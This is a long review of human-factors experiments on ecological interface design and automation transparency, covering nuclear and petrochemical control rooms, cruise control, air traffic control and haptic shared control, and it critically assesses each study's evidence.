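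Researchers taught 16 aerospace students five rules that air traffic controllers use to keep aircraft apart, such as sending the slower of two aircraft behind the faster one. Half of the students practised with an air traffic control version of the wedge display, which showed that there was more room to turn behind the faster aircraft. The others practised with an ordinary radar screen. The researchers then tested everyone on the ordinary screen.

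The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they resolved conflicts. But judging by what they said aloud as they worked, the students who had trained with the wedges reasoned more about what they were doing and thought about goals beyond avoiding the immediate conflict. So there was no sign that two days with the display had made them dependent on it, but with only eight students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

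## Experiments on ecological displays in process control

Students spent six months running DURESS II, a later version of the simulated plant that Vicente and Rasmussen used as their example. One group used an ecological display and the other a mimic display. Both groups started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, the group with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

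The study lasted six months, which gave the mimic group time to catch up if the new display's only advantage was that it was easier to learn. Individuals also differed substantially, so the display was far from the only influence on their performance.

The mimic display left out some of the information in the ecological one, as in Vicente and Rasmussen's own comparison, so the shapes may not account for all of the benefit. The researchers acknowledged that the mimic display might look like a straw man but replied that real control rooms were often similar. That answer is good enough for a plant manager considering whether to replace existing screens.

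The early reports found no difference between groups with and without an ecological display in ordinary tasks without plant faults. In 2014, researchers reanalyzed the learning phase of two older experiments, in which the groups had a similar mix of cognitive styles, and found one. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster and kept the process steadier. A display that helps in routine work is easier to justify, because operators may go years without a serious fault.

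### Professional operators

*Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) tested professional operators, rather than students, on a simulator of an industrial petrochemical process. The operators had to watch for several types of event, diagnose them and respond.

Jamieson compared the plant's current type of display with two ecological ones. He based the first only on an analysis of the work domain, as Vicente and Rasmussen recommended. For the second, he also analysed the operators' tasks and added the information those tasks required. With either ecological display, operators finished the trials sooner and took fewer control actions than with the current type. Taking fewer actions is probably a good sign, since Bainbridge reported that experienced operators need very few to bring a process to a new level.

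Only the operators with the combined display also diagnosed faults better and scored higher on performance. This result fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that showing the work domain should help most with diagnosis. It suggests that describing the system and describing the job are both useful, even though designers who use the ecological method often treat descriptions of the job as a source of blind spots.

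### Six crews at Halden

In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) applied ecological interface design to a nuclear control room. They used the Halden Reactor Project's full-scope simulator in Norway, which copies a Swedish boiling water reactor, and recruited six licensed crews from the Swedish plant.

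Each crew consisted of a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the secondary side of the plant, which includes the turbine, the condenser that turns its exhaust steam back into water, and the feedwater system that returns the water. The researchers therefore analysed only the six turbine operators among the twelve participants.

Every crew used three types of display:

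- *Traditional* displays were a computerised version of the plant's original wall panels.
- *Advanced* displays kept the mimic diagrams but added small trend graphs and some configural graphics that process experts had chosen.
- *Ecological* displays came from an analysis of the secondary side as a work domain. For the rest of the plant, the crews still had the traditional displays.

The advanced displays make this a harder test than the six-month study, because the ecological displays were compared with an improved conventional design as well as an old one. All three conditions used the same alarm screens and the same way of operating the controls.

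The crews went through six scenarios, three with disturbances that the plant's procedures covered and three with unanticipated events that no procedure could resolve. Each crew used each type of display in one scenario of each kind, in an order that varied between crews.

The researchers also divided every scenario into two phases. During the detection phase, which lasted five to ten minutes, something was going wrong but no alarm had sounded. The simulator then paused briefly while the operators rated their workload. The first alarm came within a minute of the restart and began the mitigation phase, in which the crew had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the problem. The detection phase is more relevant to silent compensation because the operator has only the displays to go by. The paper doesn't say whether an automatic controller was hiding any of these faults.

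Before the experiment, process experts wrote down what a good operator would do at each point. An expert then watched the crews and gave them between 0 and 3 points for each item. The score therefore measures how closely the crews followed an ideal solution, not how quickly they noticed a fault. Earlier studies had found a single rater reliable enough, but the rater in this experiment presumably knew which display each crew was using.

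### What the numbers mean

Some scenarios kept operators busier than others, and busy operators may score badly whichever display they use, so Lau and colleagues controlled for workload statistically. They estimated how the scores varied with the operators' own workload ratings, subtracted that variation, and compared what was left. The table shows the four results about the displays.

| Question | F | p |
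|---|---|---|
| Did the displays differ on average? | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Did the difference depend on whether procedures applied? | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| Did it depend on the phase? | 8.09 | below 0.01 |
| Did it depend on the combination of procedures and phase? | 6.08 | 0.02 |

*F* is the ratio of the variation that follows the pattern in question to the variation that looks like noise. If the pattern did not exist, *F* should be near 1, as it is in the first row. In the last row, the variation that follows the pattern was about six times as large as the noise. The *p* value of 0.02 means that if there were no real effect of this kind, chance would produce one at least this strong in about 2 experiments out of 100.

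The last row is a *three-way interaction*, meaning that the difference between the displays depended on the combination of scenario and phase. The test doesn't show which display did better or where, so Lau and colleagues plotted the averages. The ecological displays did noticeably better in the detection phase of the scenarios without procedures, and the differences elsewhere were negligible. The interaction accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, a substantial share for one pattern in such a complicated task, but most of the variation came from other causes.

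Papers often write the result as F(2,9) = 6.08. The 2 is the number of independent differences among the three displays. The 9 is the number of independent comparisons left for estimating the noise. Six crews provide ten, and the correction for workload used up one. With so few comparisons, the estimate of the noise is itself rough.

The researchers had predicted that the ecological displays would help most in scenarios without procedures. The simplest test of that prediction, in the second row of the table, was not significant, and the effect they found was narrower. They tested seven effects, and if none were real, seven independent tests would still produce at least one *p* value below 0.05 about 30% of the time. But two of the seven were significant, and the advantage appeared in the kind of scenario where the theory predicted it, so chance is not the most likely explanation.

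The correction for workload also needs some caution, because one of the five workload questions asked operators how much trouble they had with vague displays or missing information. Their answers depend partly on the display, so the correction may have removed some of the effect the experiment was meant to measure, or distorted it. The paper gives only the corrected scores.

### What six crews can support

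The central finding is based on six scores, one for each operator who watched for an undocumented fault with the ecological displays. The scores cover between half an hour and an hour of monitoring in total. There were only three such faults, and if the researchers balanced the order evenly, only two crews saw each fault with each display. One fault that happened to show up well on the mass balance could therefore have had a large influence on the result.

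On the other hand, the operators came from the plant that the traditional displays imitated and had only about seven hours of training in the laboratory, so familiarity should have favoured the traditional displays. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that an ecological display can help licensed operators notice a fault that nobody planned for. It can't show reliably how much such a display helps, or whether the same would happen with another plant and design team.

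Two further analyses looked at the same crews' situation awareness. Burns, Jamieson and colleagues found that it was better with the ecological displays in scenarios the plant was not designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures. The ecological displays had no such advantage where procedures were available, and the researchers recommended adding task-based displays for those situations, much as Jamieson had done in his combined design.

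Kwok (2007), in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*, drew a more modest conclusion from three measures of awareness. Operators new to the ecological displays had awareness comparable to that of operators using conventional ones, and Kwok expected them to improve with more training. Both conclusions can be true if a benefit in a few scenarios disappears when all the scenarios are taken together. But the analyses share the same six crews, so their agreement with the performance scores isn't an independent replication.

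*Design and evaluation of ecological interface for Feedwater Deaerating Tank* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) provides some independent support. It again compared traditional, improved and ecological displays of part of a nuclear plant. Operators had significantly higher situation awareness in unexpected events with the ecological display than with either of the others. The experiment again had only six operators.

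### After the first alarm

The theory predicts that an ecological display will also help operators deal with a fault once they have found it, but at Halden the advantage disappeared after the first alarm. Lau and colleagues offer two explanations. Dealing with a fault may take less reasoning than detecting it, because operators who have decided what is wrong mostly carry out their plan. The designers also had not invented a new way of taking action, so operators controlled the plant in exactly the same way with the ecological displays as with the traditional ones.

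An experiment with a simulated factory supports the second explanation. Six graduate students scheduled parts through a group of machines, using screens that showed either graphics or plain letters and numbers, and giving commands by either dragging objects or typing. They used all four combinations of screen and control. The graphics had by far the larger effect on how well the factory met its goals, but dragging also improved a combined score of all the production measures, whichever screen the students had. Seeing the state of the system and acting on it seem to work best together, as Vicente and Rasmussen's first design principle implies.

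The alarms may offer a simpler explanation. All the crews had the same alarm screens, so after the first alarm everyone knew that something was wrong and had a clue about where. If this is what happened at Halden, the lack of a benefit after that point is less disappointing, because it means that alarms and ecological displays serve different purposes.

### A trial at the Leningrad plant

At the Leningrad nuclear plant in Russia, steam separates from boiling water in steel drums about 30 metres long on its way to the turbines. An automatic controller normally controls the water level in the drums. When it fails, or when the reactor is at low power, an operator has to balance the flows by hand, and mistakes can shut the reactor down.

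In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity*, Anokhin and Ivkin describe a display that draws the outgoing steam as a bar above each drum and the net flow of water as a bar below it. The line joining the two bars is vertical when the flows balance and slants when they don't, much like the mass-balance display for DURESS. The display also predicts the water level for the next three minutes.

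Six licensed operators tried the ecological display on the plant's full-scope simulator over four months. Each went through four exercises and three realistic faults twice, first with the conventional instruments and then with the ecological display. They responded sooner with the ecological display in 92% of the 42 comparisons and finished sooner in 80%. The reactor's emergency protection activated eight times with the conventional instruments, including four complete shutdowns, and twice with the ecological display, with no shutdowns.

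These differences are larger than those at Halden, but the order of the trials makes them hard to interpret. The operators always used the ecological display second, after practising on the same disturbance. The new display also put everything on one screen. With the conventional instruments, operators kept walking between the control desk and panels at the back of the room, and stopped acting while they read the meters there. An ordinary list of the same flows, placed next to the controls, might have saved much of that time.

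The most informative result is that the display's advantage, which was clear in most of the exercises, shrank in the realistic faults, two of which included a failure of the automatic controller. Operators knew that the controller was off during the exercises, but in the realistic faults it was on at the beginning and sometimes gave wrong commands. The display showed the flows of water and steam but didn't directly show that the controller was doing the wrong thing, so operators had to wait until the flows were out of balance, and then a little longer to make sure that the controller was not going to correct them.

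So a display can show the process accurately and still leave out the part of the system that has failed. Anokhin and Ivkin recommended software that checks the controller's behaviour, or extra graphics that make it easy to see when its commands don't match the water level. Vicente and Rasmussen's method doesn't rule this out, since a designer could treat the controller as part of the work domain. But the Leningrad designers had analysed the plant's functions and the operators' tasks, and they still didn't learn that the controller's behaviour was missing until people used the display. They concluded that theoretical analysis alone could not produce an ideal interface. This is hard to reconcile with Vicente and Rasmussen's view that experiments need to test only the form of a display.

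The vertical line could also encourage operators to correct an imbalance too quickly. If the level in the drum is falling, the obvious response is to add a lot of water until the flows balance. The added water is colder than the mixture inside, so some steam bubbles collapse and the level falls further. An operator who then adds still more will see the level rise steeply once the water heats up. The predicted level on the display should warn of this, but a person in a hurry may ignore it. Anokhin and Ivkin therefore proposed a second line to mark an intermediate target, so that operators would increase the flow in steps.

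### When sensors are missing

An ecological display needs more measurements than a mimic display because it shows balances as well as individual readings. By the data-processing inequality, no design can add information the sensors did not collect. A designer can still calculate a missing value from other readings, and the result may look as reliable on the screen as a real measurement.

Suppose the leaking tank has no meter on its outflow, and the designer assumes that any water that comes in and isn't stored goes to customers. At minute 10 the inflow is 11 litres per second and the level is steady, so the display puts the outflow at 11. The shape is then a perfect rectangle, just as it would be on a morning when customers were using slightly more water. The calculation has assumed the balance that the shape is supposed to test. A mimic display with the same instruments would show an inflow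 of 11 and no reading for the outflow. The operator would not discover the leak from that display either, but it would not seem to rule a leak out.

Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson tested how much the choice of instruments matters by comparing an ecological display with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments, each with either a full set of sensors or only the minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and the full set of sensors. Reducing the sensors to the minimum hurt performance much more with the ecological display than with the conventional diagram. Performance was then slightly worse with the ecological display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

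This experiment also helps answer the objection to the early DURESS studies. Each display had a version with full instrumentation, so better sensors alone could not explain the ecological display's lead. The way it combined and presented the readings must have contributed.

*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999), a dissertation, gave more detail from a simulated pasteurisation plant. The ecological display seemed to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors measured the values it showed. When the software derived those values from sensors elsewhere in the process, people were still good at detecting that something was wrong and reasoning about it in general, but they were less accurate about the cause. They may have seen that a balance was broken but been unable to tell whether the plant or the calculation was at fault.

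Sensor failures did not make it harder to keep the plant steady with either display. Averaged over all conditions, Reising found neither display better for diagnosis or control. He suggested that the ecological display might improve if its designers also analysed the operators' activities, the same addition that improved diagnosis in Jamieson's study.

Sensor noise was less of a problem than missing sensors. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) used another version of the simulated plant, DURESS III, and gradually increased the random error in some of its sensors. At every level of noise, participants with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than those with the other display. They also had fewer and shorter swings around the target.

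A noisy meter still carries some information that a missing one doesn't, because its errors partly cancel out over time and a person watching a jittering line may be able to see where it is heading. But St-Cyr and colleagues measured how well people controlled the plant, while Reising and Sanderson's main result concerned diagnosis. Noise might do more harm in diagnosis, when an operator has to decide whether a small gap in a mass balance comes from a leak or an inaccurate meter.

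The practical lesson for a plant that wants an ecological display is to check its sensors before designing the display. Reising extended the abstraction hierarchy so that designers can use it to work out which sensors a display needs. If some are missing and the plant won't install them, the designer could mark calculated values so that operators can tell them from measured ones. This would not restore operators' ability to diagnose faults, but it would show them which parts of the display to doubt.

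### Where the evidence is strong

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed more than thirty years of work on the method and concluded that it had been "remarkably successful" in improving performance in law-driven domains, where physical laws govern what can happen. Process control is the main example. Both have long helped develop the method, and their review was selective rather than a statistical combination of every experiment, so it may underrepresent failures. Still, their conclusion fits the direction of most results above.

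They found that researchers had largely ignored intent-driven domains, in which people's purposes matter more than physical laws. In information search, for example, what counts as a good result depends on what the person is looking for. The designer of a display for such a domain has no conservation law to draw, such as the mass balance of a tank, and must find some other constraint that still holds when things go wrong. Experiments are lacking, so it is unclear whether anyone can do this well.

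Few studies had addressed displays for senses other than sight. This gap is important because people hear or feel many tacit signals. An operator looking at another screen can't see a side of the rectangle start to slope, but might still hear a change in a continuous sound. The experiments in this section don't show whether a sound based on a mass balance would work better than a simple alarm.

### Why adoption has been slow

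Plants have many reasons to want better displays. Jamieson put the cost of abnormal events to the petrochemical industry at billions of dollars a year. Yet *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* reports on visits to three refineries where none of the systems helped operators make decisions. The systems supplied data that operators had to put together themselves. The researchers who ran the factory experiment heard much the same from a modern, profitable production facility, where the screens showed mostly letters and numbers and operators worked mainly from a keyboard.

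In *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain*, the journal version of the Halden study, Lau and colleagues write that the small number of tests in representative settings is holding back the nuclear industry's adoption of ecological displays. A regulator has little reason to accept a new control room based on experiments with students. But realistic tests need licensed operators and full-scope simulators, and both are scarce. The Halden researchers limited their work to the secondary side partly because more turbine operators would be available.

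The effort required is another obstacle, though perhaps not the largest. Lau and Jamieson (2006), in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*, report that an analyst with no knowledge of nuclear plants needed about three months to analyse the condenser and its related systems, with ten days of help from a process expert. This is not much by the standards of a nuclear plant, but the condenser was only one of three sections into which the team divided the secondary side, and the figure excludes designing, programming and testing the displays. The level of physical laws took the most time to analyse, and it also gives the method most of its advantage.

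A plant also can't buy an ecological display off the shelf, because each plant needs its own analysis. It is hard to know what the label "ecological" guarantees. McIlroy and Stanton found that 40% of the applications they reviewed didn't cite the distinction between skills, rules and knowledge, one of the method's two foundations.

Ecological displays need additional sensors, and Reising warned that current instrumentation technology and plants' policies for specifying instruments might hinder their adoption. A plant that buys the graphics without the sensors could end up with the combination that did worst in his experiment with Sanderson.

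Plants that adopt the method will probably do so in stages, as they modernise their control rooms. The crews at Halden used ecological displays for the turbine side and traditional ones for the reactor. Lau and colleagues regarded this mixture as a limitation of their experiment but also as typical of industrial practice. They knew of no published research on whether the two kinds of display work well side by side.

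## Experiments on displays that show what automation is doing

Anyone who supervises automation has to follow both the process and the controller acting on it. The ecological display at the Leningrad plant left out the controller. In the leaking tank, the mass balance shows that water is missing, but the supervisor also needs to know how far the controller has opened the valve to make up the loss (its effort), how much more water it can add (its limit), and that it will keep opening the valve as long as the leak grows (its intention). A supervisor who didn't know this might open a second valve to help and be puzzled when nothing changed, because the controller would close its own valve by the same amount.

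*Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* calls this kind of knowledge *automation awareness*. It consists of perceiving what the automation is doing, understanding what that means for the plant, and estimating what it will do next. Designers try to support it through *automation transparency*, the principle that an interface should make the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly observable.

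Engineers in some other fields, however, call a system transparent when its users don't notice it at all. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call this *seeing through* automation and distinguish it from *seeing into* it. Their example of choosing wrongly between them is the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. The flight manual didn't mention it. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots had no display of what it was doing or why.

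Skraaning and colleagues don't conclude that all automation should be transparent. Electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car that is losing its grip, saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little reason to show drivers how it works. Drivers hardly ever have to take over from it, and transparency matters more when a person is the backup for the automation.

### Showing drivers the limits of cruise control

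Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses radar to keep a car at a set time interval behind the one in front. It can brake only gently. In the experiment reported in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2006), the limit was 0.28 *g*, which slows the car by about 2.7 metres per second every second. If the car in front brakes at 0.9 *g* for half a second, it slows by about 4.4 metres per second, while the ACC can slow its own car by at most 1.4. The gap is then closing at 3 metres per second even though the ACC is working as designed. The driver has to notice this and brake, but the gap may at first change too slowly for anyone to see.

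Drivers often don't know the limits of adaptive cruise control (ACC). In research on early adopters conducted for the US road safety agency, NHTSA, only two participants understood that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles.

Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design to draw the situation as a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. Three quantities control the shape:

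- its vertical position shows the *time headway*, the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed
- its width shows the closing speed
- its height shows the closing speed divided by the distance, which is the inverse of the time to collision

A driver doing 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind another car, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car in front slows to 20 metres per second, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and a collision is 7.5 seconds away. The display shows a triangle like a yield sign when the driver is catching up, and a trapezoid when the other car is pulling away. As the gap closes, the shape grows and sinks on the screen, much as a real car looms in the windscreen. Dashed lines mark the limits of the adaptive cruise control's braking, and the driver has to act once the shape crosses them.

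Twenty-four people tried the system in a driving simulator, half of them with the display. Each made four 20-minute drives, two in rain and two in heavy traffic, and could use the ACC on one drive in each condition. In rain, the radar lost the car in front for up to five seconds and the ACC sped up. In traffic, the car in front repeatedly braked harder than the ACC could. The drivers also had to listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them.

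In traffic, drivers with the display took about the same time to brake however severe the problem was, while those without it took longer as the problem got worse. Drivers with the display also braked further from the car in front and had no collisions, compared with five in the other group. Seppelt and Lee report a *p* value of 0.025 for the collisions, which is too low for so few collisions. If each collision was equally likely to happen in either group, all five would fall in the same group one time in 16. One driver may also have had several of them. The braking times and distances are better evidence.

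With or without the display, drivers used the ACC about two-thirds of the time when it was working normally. The two groups differed in when they took over. A statistical grouping of the interventions identified ten in traffic that came before the hardest braking, and drivers with the display made eight of them. However, the overall proportion of safe interventions didn't differ significantly between the groups.

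The display did not seem to distract anyone either. In the rain drives, people who had it answered the restaurant questions in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for people without it, and were just as accurate. The difference in response time was similar in traffic but narrowly missed statistical significance.

The display did not help drivers respond to the radar failures in rain. One reason is that both groups tended to switch the ACC off in rain, which left few failures to compare. Another is that the shape froze when the radar lost the car in front but also faded to grey as the rain got heavier, and Seppelt and Lee think the fading hid the freezing. A better design could fix that, but the display relied on the same radar as the ACC. When the radar loses the car in front, any display that relies on it cannot show where that car is and can only prompt the driver to look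 at the road.

It's also unclear how much of the benefit in traffic came from seeing the automation. The display helped people keep a steadier distance even when they drove without ACC, so they may have gained mostly from a better view of the other car. The dashed lines were the only part that described the ACC, and the instructions didn't explain them.

Seppelt and Lee suggested that informing drivers may be better than warning them, but their first experiment did not include warnings. They compared the two in a simulator study with 48 drivers, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019). Drivers who received continuous information about how close the ACC was to its limits relied on it more appropriately than drivers who received only warnings. They also understood it better and more often acted before they had to. In a second experiment, a display that combined pictures and sound worked better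 than either alone.

The simulated ACC in the first study failed up to 44 times in a 20-minute drive, far more often than any real system would. Seppelt and Lee expect the display to help even more when failures are rare, because drivers then become complacent. That is plausible, but a driver who has gone a year without needing the yellow shape may also have stopped looking at it.

### Constraints as a check on the automation

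Air traffic controllers may soon spend more time judging a computer's solutions than working out their own. Conventional software for keeping aircraft apart predicts how close two aircraft will come and how soon, and raises an alert if both numbers are too small. Van Paassen and colleagues call this software a black box because it can give a solution without showing the problem. Their own displays use the wedge-shaped zones described earlier to show the problem to the controller.

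The geometry is fairly simple. Suppose another aircraft is 50 nautical miles away and has to stay at least 5 miles away. Subtracting its velocity from one's own gives the relative velocity, which is how one's aircraft moves as seen from the other. If neither aircraft turns, they will come too close when the relative velocity points within an angle θ of the line between them, where

sin θ = 5/50,

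so θ is about 5.7 degrees. All such velocities together form a wedge. But pilots choose their own speed and heading, not a relative velocity, so the display adds the other aircraft's velocity back and shifts the whole wedge. The result is a map of the speeds and headings to avoid. If a computer advises a left turn, the controller can see whether the new heading falls inside a wedge, without knowing how the computer reached its advice.

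Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) tested this use of the display in *Ecological interface design: supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task*. Sixteen participants monitored automation whose advice sometimes relied on faulty data. When the display explicitly linked the zones to the aircraft that caused them, participants were significantly better at detecting and diagnosing faults in complex traffic. But they also tended to take control from the automation whether or not it was faulty, perhaps because people who can see several good solutions don't want to accept the computer's.

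This kind of check depends on the accuracy of the model behind the display. In the first versions of the cockpit display, van Paassen and colleagues assumed that an aircraft could turn instantly. Because turning takes time, a pilot who chose a heading just outside the wedge could still end up in a conflict. Anyone checking automated advice against that display could have approved an unsafe turn. Later versions accounted for the time needed to turn.

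For mobile robots, the most useful constraint to display may be the space around the machine. *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation* (Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks, 2007) describes a display that combines the camera picture, a map and a model of the robot in one three-dimensional scene. The operator sees the robot from slightly behind, drawn to scale, and can judge whether it will fit through a gap. A conventional screen shows the map and video side by side, so the operator has to divide attention between them. In simulated and real-world studies, people generally drove better with the combined view. It supplies some of what a single camera leaves out, but it doesn't show where a robot that steers itself will go next. A designer would have to add the robot's planned path to the scene.

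### Showing the automation's reasons

The strongest tests of transparency with professional operators come from nuclear control-room simulators. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of automation that acts on individual parts of the plant, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block unsafe actions). Crews performed better with this information.

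In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Transparency brought no comparable benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn designers not to assume that transparency will also help with automation that behaves like an agent.

The experiments differed in too many ways to show why. The reason may be that a valve controller is simple enough to describe with a few symbols next to the valve, while an automated procedure affects many parts of the plant in turn. Operators working with the procedure also had to look at another screen and relate it to the process. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, gives this explanation some support. It found a generally beneficial trend, but the results varied with the task, the type of agent, and how far designers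 had built the extra information into the main display.

Much of the research on agents follows a US military model called Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency, which has three levels. At the first level, the agent's display shows its goals and current actions. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the outcomes it predicts. For example, a drone-planning agent might show its chosen route at the first level, add that it chose the route to save fuel at the second, and add the drone's predicted arrival time at the third.

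In 2020 Skraaning and colleagues judged the evidence for this model too inconsistent to validate it. Performance did not consistently improve as people saw more levels. Trust rose convincingly in some experiments, but in others it rose only in part of the data. Effects on workload were mostly weak, as were the few on situation awareness. Different teams had also put different information at the same level, so it was hard to say what the experiments had tested.

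More recent work is a little more encouraging about decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues report in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose how much to see, which some designers hope will prevent overload, was no better than giving everyone a fixed amount.

Showing people an automated system's reasoning can also do harm. In one experiment, people who received additional but ambiguous information about an automated agent's reasoning decided faster and performed worse, which suggests they had stopped checking its proposals. In another, researchers varied how much an automated system displayed and whether people could choose when to hand over tasks. Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust, and letting people choose did more to help them rely on the system appropriately. People had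 the best situation awareness when they had that choice and used the less transparent display.

Skraaning and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment at Halden in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. The researchers varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios at the same time, so the extra information may not have been the only cause. But overload is still a risk in any control room where operators already have too many signals to sort through, as at the two Canadian nuclear plants.

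It is hard to know how far these laboratory findings apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies in an influential 2014 analysis of automation's effects on people had participants who weren't students. In one of the four, military personnel did a task outside their own expertise.

### Sound and force

A visual display works only when somebody looks at it. *Sonification*, which turns data into continuous sound, can reach people who are looking at something else. Operating theatres have used a simple form for decades. A pulse oximeter beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls when the patient's blood carries less oxygen.

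Watson and Sanderson (2004) extended this to breathing in *Sonification Supports Eyes-Free Respiratory Monitoring and Task Time-Sharing*. Their sound conveyed how fast a simulated patient under anaesthesia was breathing, how much air each breath moved, and how much carbon dioxide the patient breathed out. Anaesthetists listening to it stayed well aware of the patient's condition while doing another task, and did that task better than when they had to watch a monitor. The sound helped them divide their attention, much as an engine note or the hum of a pump does for someone nearby. Watson and Sanderson also found that some apparent differences between sounds came from how readily people reported a change rather than how well they could hear it.

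The same method might suit the leaking tank. If the pitch of a quiet tone followed the valve's position, it would rise for 50 minutes while the level stayed normal. But a change that slow would be hard to hear, and the operator would probably get used to it. A second, fixed tone marking the normal position would give the operator a comparison, but it would also add noise to the room.

Touch can convey what the automation is doing even more directly. Under *traded control*, either the person or the machine steers. In *haptic shared control*, both act on the same wheel or stick at the same time, so the person feels the machine's effort as a force. A haptic lane-keeping system turns the wheel to steer the car towards the centre of the lane, and the driver can yield to the force or resist it. An accelerator pedal can also push back as the car closes on another, so the driver feels a change that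 is hard to judge by eye.

Shared control lets a person feel the automation compensating. The China Airlines autopilot also turned the pilots' control wheel, but the captain's hands weren't on it. Shared control works as a cue only because the person has to keep holding on, so they give up some of the rest that automation was supposed to provide.

The guiding force on the wheel can be continuous or can begin only when the driver strays outside a set band. A driving simulator experiment found that both kinds prevented large errors. With continuous guidance, drivers stayed closer to the centre and were more satisfied, but they also resisted the wheel more. Their driving was briefly affected when continuous guidance was switched off, which didn't happen with the banded kind. Drivers may come to treat the force as part of the car. The after-effect looks like a smaller version of the loss of skill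 that worried Bainbridge, and it appeared within a single experiment.

Conflicts between drivers and a fixed guidance system arise because the system treats only one line through a curve as correct, while drivers can reasonably cut the corner slightly or keep to the middle. In a test of three haptic lane-keeping systems in a real vehicle, none worked well or pleased drivers in curves. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* reports that conflicts decrease when the controller includes a model of the driver's behavior. Most of the evidence still comes from simulators.

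A push on the wheel also shows the driver which way the automation is steering, but not why. A driver who feels a sudden pull to the left may resist it unless they have seen the obstacle on the right. In *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance*, Vreugdenhil therefore added a visual display to the force.

### Which remedy helped with what

The table compares the three approaches. They overlap, since the yellow shape in Seppelt and Lee's car both showed a constraint and was a continuous cue. No experiment tested all three against the same fault, so the table can't show how they rank.

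| | System's constraints | Automation's reasoning | Continuous sound, force or feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Better in heavy traffic and air traffic control, no benefit in rain | Mixed, with better results for simple plant automation than for automated procedures | Better awareness during another task |
| Taking over | Faster braking, but some needless takeovers in air traffic control | More accurate use of automation in Tatasciore and colleagues' study | More early responses than with warnings |
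| Trust | Rarely measured | Sometimes higher, often unchanged | More appropriate reliance on cruise control |
| Added load | None found in the car | Usually little, but overload in one Halden experiment | Drivers sometimes fought the wheel |

The evidence that people notice faults sooner is strongest for displays of constraints. These give the supervisor something to check the automation against, whereas an explanation comes from the automation itself. If a sensor feeds the automation false data, its stated reason may be logical and still wrong. If MCAS had displayed "nose too high, pushing down", the pilots would have learned what was moving the aircraft, but they would have needed a second sensor's reading or a look at the horizon to learn that the reason was false.

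Showing the automation's reasons is more useful when a person has to accept or reject a proposal and can't tell the automation's goal from the system's state. For example, a route that looks too long may be right if it avoids bad weather. Sound and force cues suit people who have to watch something else, provided the signal changes fast enough to notice.

A display is better judged by whether people rely on the automation when it works and take over when it doesn't than by how much they trust it. A display that persuades people to trust a failing controller does damage, and one that makes them distrust a good controller may lead to needless interventions. With Seppelt and Lee's continuous feedback, drivers more often relied on the automation when it worked and took over when it didn't.

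### Controllers that learn

An engineer could write down the rules and limits of the automation in most of these experiments. The dashed lines on the cruise control display, for example, came from a fixed braking limit. A controller that has learned from data may have no such limit to display, because nobody specified where it stops working well.

Speakers at a 2024 conference on nuclear regulation discussed a machine-learning controller that regulated the level in a tank at a chemical plant. Engineers had tried machine learning because a conventional controller couldn't do the job, and the trained controller worked perfectly. One proposal for using a similar controller in a nuclear plant is to restrict what it can sense and change, so that engineers can test it for its intended use.

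Confinement would also help the supervisor. A display of the tank's mass balance and the valve's limit would work just as well for a learned controller as for a conventional one. Showing what a learned controller will do next, and why, is harder. An operator who knows a conventional level controller's setpoint can predict which way the valve will move. A learned controller might open the valve early because it has learned a pattern in the morning demand, and the operator couldn't easily tell this from a fault.

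Skraaning and colleagues describe two ways to make such a system understandable. Developers can build an interpretable model from the start, or they can add an explanation afterwards to a model that people can't interpret. The researchers think operators of future plants may have to settle for the second, which would give them a simplified rationale for the automation's actions. That rationale may fit the controller's ordinary behaviour but fail in unusual situations, when the operator needs it most.

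*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes plans to test operators one at a time on a simulator of a small modular reactor. The study is meant to examine problems such as automatic systems that work against each other and automation that does not detect its own limitations. The operators will use the simulator's original screens, and the researchers also aim to find and test ways to help them.

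## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

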